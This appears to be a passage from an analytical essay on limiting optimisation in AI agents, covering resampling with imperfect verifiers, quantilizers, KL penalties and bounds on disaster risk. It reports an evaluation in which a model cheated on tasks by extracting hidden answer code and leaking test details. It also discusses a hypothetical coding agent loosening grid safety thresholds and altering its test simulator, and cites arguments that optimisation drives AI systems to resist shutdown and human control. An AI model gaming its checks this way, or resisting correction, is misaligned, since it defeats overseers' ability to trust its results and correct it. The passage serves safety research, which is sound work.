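Language models can often produce many attempts at a problem with little compute, and a program can check them. Resampling draws answers until one passes the check and returns it, so it is a first-match satisficer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that more attempts do not make a passing answer more likely to be correct. If 30 per cent of a model's answers to a problem are correct and another 10 per cent are wrong but pass, the first passing answer is correct 75 per cent of the time, however many attempts the model has, so a stronger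 model that is right 80 per cent of the time on its first attempt will always do better.

They tested this on two sets of short programming problems, using at least 200 answers per problem from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Answers passed if they met the original tests, and much more thorough versions of those tests determined which were correct. Weaker models produced a larger share of wrong answers that passed. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

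Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to each correct answer, 0 to no answer, and a penalty to each wrong answer that passed. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

A peak occurs because later attempts go to harder problems, even though every attempt at a given problem has the same chance of being right. Suppose half the problems are easy, and each attempt at an easy problem is correct 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails the check. On the hard half, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being correct and a 2 per cent chance of being wrong but passing.

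| Maximum attempts | Problems answered correctly | Wrong answers that pass | Average value if a wrong answer costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 1.0% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 50.5% | 2.0% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 54.4% | 8.8% | 0.19 |
| 100 | 65.9% | 31.7% | −0.61 |

The share of correct answers keeps rising as more attempts are allowed, so if wrong answers carry no penalty, the designer should allow as many as possible. With a penalty of 4, the best limit is two attempts. The best limit therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which Stroebl and colleagues varied but did not estimate for any real use. It also varied between models for reasons they could not identify. The ceiling on accuracy does not depend on the penalty. It applies to newer models whenever the checks on their answers accept some wrong ones, but not when a proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

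Some methods in mathematics score partial solutions with a verifier, a model trained to judge them, and continue only from the most promising ones, much as beam search does. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared this guided search with repeatedly sampling complete solutions. It tested one verifier trained on final results and another trained on individual steps. Guided search did better at first, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew to 16. Generating more candidates at each step did not help and sometimes made results worse. These problems were worse on hard questions and on questions unlike those in training, where designers most want a verifier's help.

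A likely reason is that a verifier can discard a good partial solution by scoring it too low. If a correct solution takes ten steps and the verifier has a 10 per cent chance of discarding it at each one, the solution survives only 35 per cent of the time. Repeated sampling never discards a solution partway through, so it can gain more from extra samples.

### Exploits that are easier to find than solutions

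In the row of 101 plans, a limited search helped because the exploits were hard to reach. Suppose instead that the proxy values stay the same, but plans 91 to 100 are the solutions the designer wanted and plans 1 to 90 are exploits. An agent that looks one place ahead then ends at an exploit from 90 of the 101 starting points. Only a more powerful search reliably finds an intended solution.

Difficult programming tasks can have this structure, because finding the expected answer in a badly protected file may be much easier than solving the problem. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found this kind of cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment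 or uses a forbidden strategy. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
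| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust, and says its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons anywhere near 270 hours. Still, the estimate under the most lenient scoring is more than 20 times the estimate under the strictest, so exploits could account for most of this model's apparent ability on long tasks. The model might have cheated on some tasks that it could have solved, so the figures do not establish that it found exploits because it could not solve the tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

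Limiting the number of attempts does not help much in such cases. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of finding an exploit and a 1 per cent chance of finding the intended solution, the first submission to pass is an exploit five times out of six, whatever the limit. A longer search helps only if the proxy ranks the intended solution above the exploit, and a test that both pass gives the agent no reason to continue. In the example of the ten thousand plans, a small sample gave good results only because good plans were far more common than exploits.

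### Sudden falls as agents become more capable

A system whose search is too weak to find an exploit may find it after a small improvement. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for such changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by training agents of different capability on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity for the intended concept, and others covered only part of the relevant situation. As capability increased, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four the agent's behaviour changed abruptly, which they called a phase transition.

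The researchers chose these proxies because they were faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments also do not test whether such falls are sudden, because they compared penalties rather than levels of capability.

The original row of plans shows why a fall in true value might come without warning. An agent that starts at plan 0 and looks up to 41 places away stops at plan 50, which has a true value of 10. If it can look 42 places away, it can see plan 92 from plan 50, so it moves there and ends at plan 100, which has a true value of −100. A designer who tested every range from 1 to 41 would get the same good result each time.

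## How much restraint lowers the chance of a disaster

Even a designer who cannot foresee a sudden fall in true value may be able to limit the chance of the worst outcomes. The usual argument is that disasters are rare under the reference distribution and restraint limits how much likelier they can become, so they stay rare. For example, if one action in a billion is disastrous and no action becomes more than 10 times likelier, the chance of a disaster is at most one in 100 million.

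Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. The same reasoning protects a designer only if disasters are rare at the start, the restraint is of a kind that limits rare events, and the agent can do its task within the limit.

### Why disasters might be rare at the start

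One reason restraint can help is that disasters often take skill. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted. But a highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code, risking a catastrophic blackout.

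The behaviour of skilled engineers is a more useful reference than random behaviour, but engineers avoid most disasters by choice, and that choice may depend on their circumstances. The record of engineers who each ran one regional grid is weak evidence of what they would do with control of every grid in a country. Demski and Garrabrant ask where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. Designers cannot get them by measurement alone, because to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one action in a billion is disastrous, they would have to check about three billion independent actions and find no disasters.

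### Three limits on the same disaster

Suppose a disaster has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the reference distribution. Best-of-19 sampling makes each output at most 19 times as likely, so it raises the probability of disaster to at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Its KL divergence from the reference distribution is ln 19 − 18/19, or about 2 nats.

Now suppose the designer knows only that the KL divergence is at most 2 nats. The cheapest way to raise the disaster's probability to P is to scale up all disastrous actions by the same factor and scale down everything else evenly. This uses

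$$P\ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p}$$

nats. At P = 0.114, the first term is 2.11 and the second is −0.11, so a limit of 2 nats allows a disaster about 11 per cent of the time.

Chi-squared divergence, the measure Laidlaw and colleagues used in their penalties, gives an intermediate result. For best-of-n it equals

$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 \left(n u^{n-1}\right)^2 du - 1 = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} - 1$$

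which is about 8.8 when n = 19. Raising the disaster's probability from p to P in the cheapest way uses (P − p)²/(p(1 − p)) of this divergence. Setting that equal to 8.8 gives P ≈ √(8.8 × 10⁻⁹), or about 1 in 10,000.

The table repeats these results and adds a disaster that is 1,000 times rarer.

| Limit | Highest chance if the reference probability is one in a billion | Highest chance if it is one in a trillion |
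|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio of 19 | 1.9 in 100 million | 1.9 in 100 billion |
| Chi-squared divergence of 8.8 | 9.4 in 100,000 | 3 in a million |
| KL divergence of 2 nats | 11% | 8% |

If a disaster is 1,000 times rarer before optimisation, it stays 1,000 times rarer under the limit on the probability ratio, but only about 32 times rarer under the chi-squared limit. Under the KL limit, its initial rarity makes little difference. To give the same assurance as best-of-19, a KL limit alone would have to be about 0.00000004 nats, which would leave almost no room for optimisation.

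These are worst cases. Best-of-19 has a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference distribution, yet it keeps the disaster very rare. A policy would use its whole KL allowance to make a disaster more likely only if the disaster's proxy value were enormous, which can happen when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed.

A KL penalty limits the probability ratio if the proxy has a known range. Its exact solution is the optimiser that Cross and colleagues study, with power k = 1/β. If proxy values lie between 0 and 1, this optimiser makes no action more than eᵏ times as likely as before. This limit is 2.7 at k = 1 and 22,000 at k = 10. Above about k = 21 it exceeds a billion, so it gives no assurance about a disaster whose original probability was one in a billion. A training run that only approximates the solution may exceed the limit at any k.

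Stopping a search early, or having it get stuck, does not in itself limit how much likelier an action becomes than it was under the reference distribution. A satisficer that samples from that distribution and takes the first action to pass a threshold does have a limit, but the limit depends on how hard the task is. If only one sample in a million passes, every passing action becomes a million times likelier, whether or not the designer intended that much optimisation.

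### When success is also rare

Let g be the probability of success under the reference distribution, and suppose no action becomes more than R times likelier. The agent then succeeds with probability at most Rg. To succeed with probability s, it therefore needs R to be at least s/g. If a disaster has reference probability d, the best guarantee the ratio limit can give is

$$\Pr(\text{disaster}) \;\le\; \frac{s}{g}\, d$$

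The key quantity is d/g, which measures how common disasters are compared with successes. The risk reaches the bound if every disaster counts as a success on the proxy and the agent chooses among apparent successes in proportion to their reference probabilities.

The table applies the bound to three invented tasks, with a disaster probability of one in a billion under the reference distribution each time.

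| Task | Success under the reference distribution | Success wanted | Ratio needed | Bound on disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a familiar software fault | 30% | 90% | 3 | 3 in a billion |
| Solve a hard engineering problem | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 5 in a million |
| Find the first cure for a disease | 1 in a trillion | 50% | 500 billion | None |

Restraint works as intended for the software fault. For the cure, however, the formula gives an upper bound of 500, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a risk below one in a million while finding the cure half the time, the designer would need a reference probability of disaster below 2 in 10¹⁸, which nobody could establish by sampling.

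A disaster may be unlikely even without a bound, perhaps because every disastrous plan would fail the proxy's tests or because the proxy would rank safe cures first. But the designer would then be relying on knowledge of the proxy rather than on restraint. This is a serious limitation for advanced AI, since Marklund and colleagues say the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do.

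A designer can make success more common by choosing a better reference distribution. If specialists with a year to work would find the cure once in 1,000 attempts, the agent needs a ratio of only 500 to succeed half the time. But those specialists may have equipment that makes disasters more likely, so the change helps only if d/g falls.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that avoids unprecedented events without knowing how rare they are. The agent considers a set of models of the world and judges each action by the model in which that action turns out worst. When no action looks worthwhile, it lets a human mentor act instead. The set will probably still contain a model in which causing an event that has never happened is worth nothing. As the agent's pessimism approaches its maximum, the probability that an action it chose itself is ever the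 first to cause the event approaches 0, though an action the mentor chose might still be the first. The result applies to events that a computer can recognise within certain limits on time and memory.

The agent asks for help less and less often as it learns. But the theorem applies to a first cure as well as a first catastrophe, so the mentor may have to take the decisive step towards either. The theorem also gives no protection against a kind of disaster that has already happened.

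### Ten decisions in a row

The 1/q bound on a quantilizer's expected cost applies to a single choice. Over ten choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times more likely than under the base distribution.

Suppose the coding agent on the energy grid reviews a safety threshold ten times, and the grid fails only if all ten reviews loosen it. Engineers, whose behaviour is the reference policy, loosen it slightly in one review out of ten, independently each time, so all ten reviews loosen it once in 10 billion sequences. If looser thresholds reduce the outage count used as the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loosens the threshold at every review and the grid is certain to fail, even though each choice is at most 10 times as likely as it would be for an engineer.

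The designer can instead apply the limit once, to whole policies, so that the agent picks at random from the top tenth of complete ways of handling all ten reviews. The combined ratio is then at most 10, so the chance that the grid fails is at most one in a billion per sequence. The agent loosens the threshold 2.8 times on average instead of ten. Separate limits on each review would need a q of about 79 per cent to give the same guarantee, which is close to imitation.

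Compounding matters most for disasters that build up through ordinary actions. If a single action causes the disaster, and the reference policy takes such an action with probability at most d in every situation the agent might reach, then ten choices with q = 0.1 give a total risk of at most 100d. That is only 10 times the reference policy's own limit of 10d. But the agent may move into situations where ordinary behaviour is more dangerous, and d would have to be large enough to cover those too.

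A limit on whole policies does not make hard tasks safe. If a task takes ten steps and the reference policy has a one in ten chance of getting each right, its chance of completing the task is one in 10 billion. Reliable success then requires a probability ratio of about 10 billion, whether the designer limits the whole policy or each step.

In environments with a finite number of states, one version of the quantilizer limits how much more time the agent spends in any state than the reference policy does. An algorithm can compute it in a reasonable time, but only from a correct model of the environment. This version protects against harms that depend on the current state, so in the grid example the state would have to record how far earlier reviews had loosened the threshold.

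### Many copies at once

A low risk per choice can still produce frequent disasters if there are enough choices. Suppose a million copies of an agent each make 100 choices a day, with q = 0.1 and a disaster probability of one in a billion under the reference distribution. The bound allows an average of one disaster a day. At that rate, if the choices are independent, the chance of at least one disaster on any given day is 63 per cent. People making the same number of choices would cause a disaster about every ten days, but they may never have made so many.

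Copies can also cause harm together that none would cause alone. MIRI gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose each of 1,000 human traders has a 10 per cent chance of selling on a bad day. If they decide independently, about 100 sell. If 1,000 quantilizers with q = 0.1 replace them and all rank selling first, all 1,000 sell at once. Each copy stays within its limit, but the reference distribution would practically never produce their combined behaviour.

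If the combined ratio were limited to 10, each of the 1,000 copies could make an action only about 0.2 per cent likelier. The alternative is to choose the behaviour of all copies together, which is hard when different companies run them.

### Whether restraint is worth its cost

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) considers satisficers and quantilizers as protection against reward flaws that developers cannot detect during training. These designs rely on the intuition that finding an exploit takes more optimisation than finding the intended behaviour. But the restraint weakens all of an agent's planning and execution, including the harmless parts, so Shah and colleagues expect a significant loss of performance and doubt that the protection would be worth that loss.

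The bound on success is most restrictive on tasks where the reference distribution rarely succeeds. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise success from 30 per cent to 100 per cent on a familiar task, if the proxy ranked the successes first. On a task where the reference distribution succeeds 1 per cent of the time, it could reach only 10 per cent. The objection that restraint limits performance is therefore much stronger for work at the edge of human ability than for routine work, where a mild limit may barely reduce performance.

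Shah and colleagues also discuss restricting the kind of optimisation used. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests could learn to write easy ones and then pass them. Farquhar and colleagues, whom they cite, describe preventing this by training the agent without rewarding test-writing for its effect on later code. Instead, an overseer rewards tests that look useful, and may reject easy ones even without noticing the exploit they would allow. This removes the incentive for exploits that take several steps, but can also leave the agent unable to make long plans. Another option is to train the agent to do reasonably well across many possible worlds, so that it does not rely too heavily on one description of its situation.

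Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these options also reduce performance. They add that developers have not tested most such approaches in frontier systems, though they have tested short-horizon training with an overseer's approval. Their judgement about how much performance quantilizers and satisficers would lose is therefore a prediction rather than a measurement.

Maier and colleagues argue for a general limit because they think some mistakes would be irreversible. They say that training never fully achieves its objective, and that the objective never fully captures what developers want. As general-purpose systems become more capable, optimisation also favours behaviour that helps with almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Human control rules out some high-scoring strategies, so stronger optimisation favours resisting it. Beyond some level of capability, people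 could no longer correct the system. Since nobody can locate that level in advance, Maier and colleagues recommend stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot be optimised beyond a certain point.

A company that stops training too soon can usually resume, but it may have no way to recover from losing control. This is a good reply to the objection that not knowing where the peak is also counts against stopping early. It is less useful for deciding what the limit should be, because no one can tell how large a margin is enough without knowing where the danger lies. Neither early stopping nor a smaller model gives the protection of a limit on probability ratios.

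Marklund and colleagues argue that specifying a safe proxy, instead of relying on restraint, would take too much information. Their lower bound on this information is roughly the amount needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must describe to be reasonably sure that at least one is attainable. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

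These figures depend heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the safety threshold in Marklund and colleagues' formula is 0.5, and the average true reward plus half its standard deviation is 0.01 for an agent optimising an arbitrary reward. The information per outcome is then only 2.3 bits, and a billion outcomes would take about 290 megabytes. The basic theorem also assumes that the agent can't learn about one outcome from information about another, although an extension allows for groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues see limits on capability as a drawback, and suggest that learning people's preferences during use might avoid the need for them.

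Much of the disagreement about a general limit is about whether developers would notice trouble in time. Shah and colleagues plan on the assumption that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as computing power and research effort grow, so developers can test and correct their safeguards along the way. Maier and colleagues assume that the dangerous point cannot be found beforehand. The abrupt changes in Pan and colleagues' experiments give some support to the second view, but those small simulations do not show how much warning developers of general-purpose systems would get.

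### Raising the limit step by step

Even a good initial limit may not last. Demski and Garrabrant describe a quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". Users see the apparent improvement each time they turn the knob, but may see no sign of the risk.

Suppose a company starts with q = 0.1 and halves it whenever it wants better results, making 10,000 choices at each setting. As before, a disaster has a reference probability of one in a billion and always ranks high enough for the quantilizer to select it. After ten halvings, the risk per choice has grown 1,024-fold, from one in 100 million to about one in 100,000. The company still has an 81 per cent chance of having seen no disasters, in which case it could easily conclude from its record that every reduction had been safe.

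Competition would add to the temptation to relax a limit on optimisation, because any company could gain performance by relaxing it slightly. This would make the limit especially vulnerable to a race to the bottom, which Shah and colleagues call for broad agreement on safety standards to prevent. Calculating q from measured errors in the proxy leaves less room for such adjustments than choosing it by hand, but a company could still repeat the measurement with easier examples or ignore the result.
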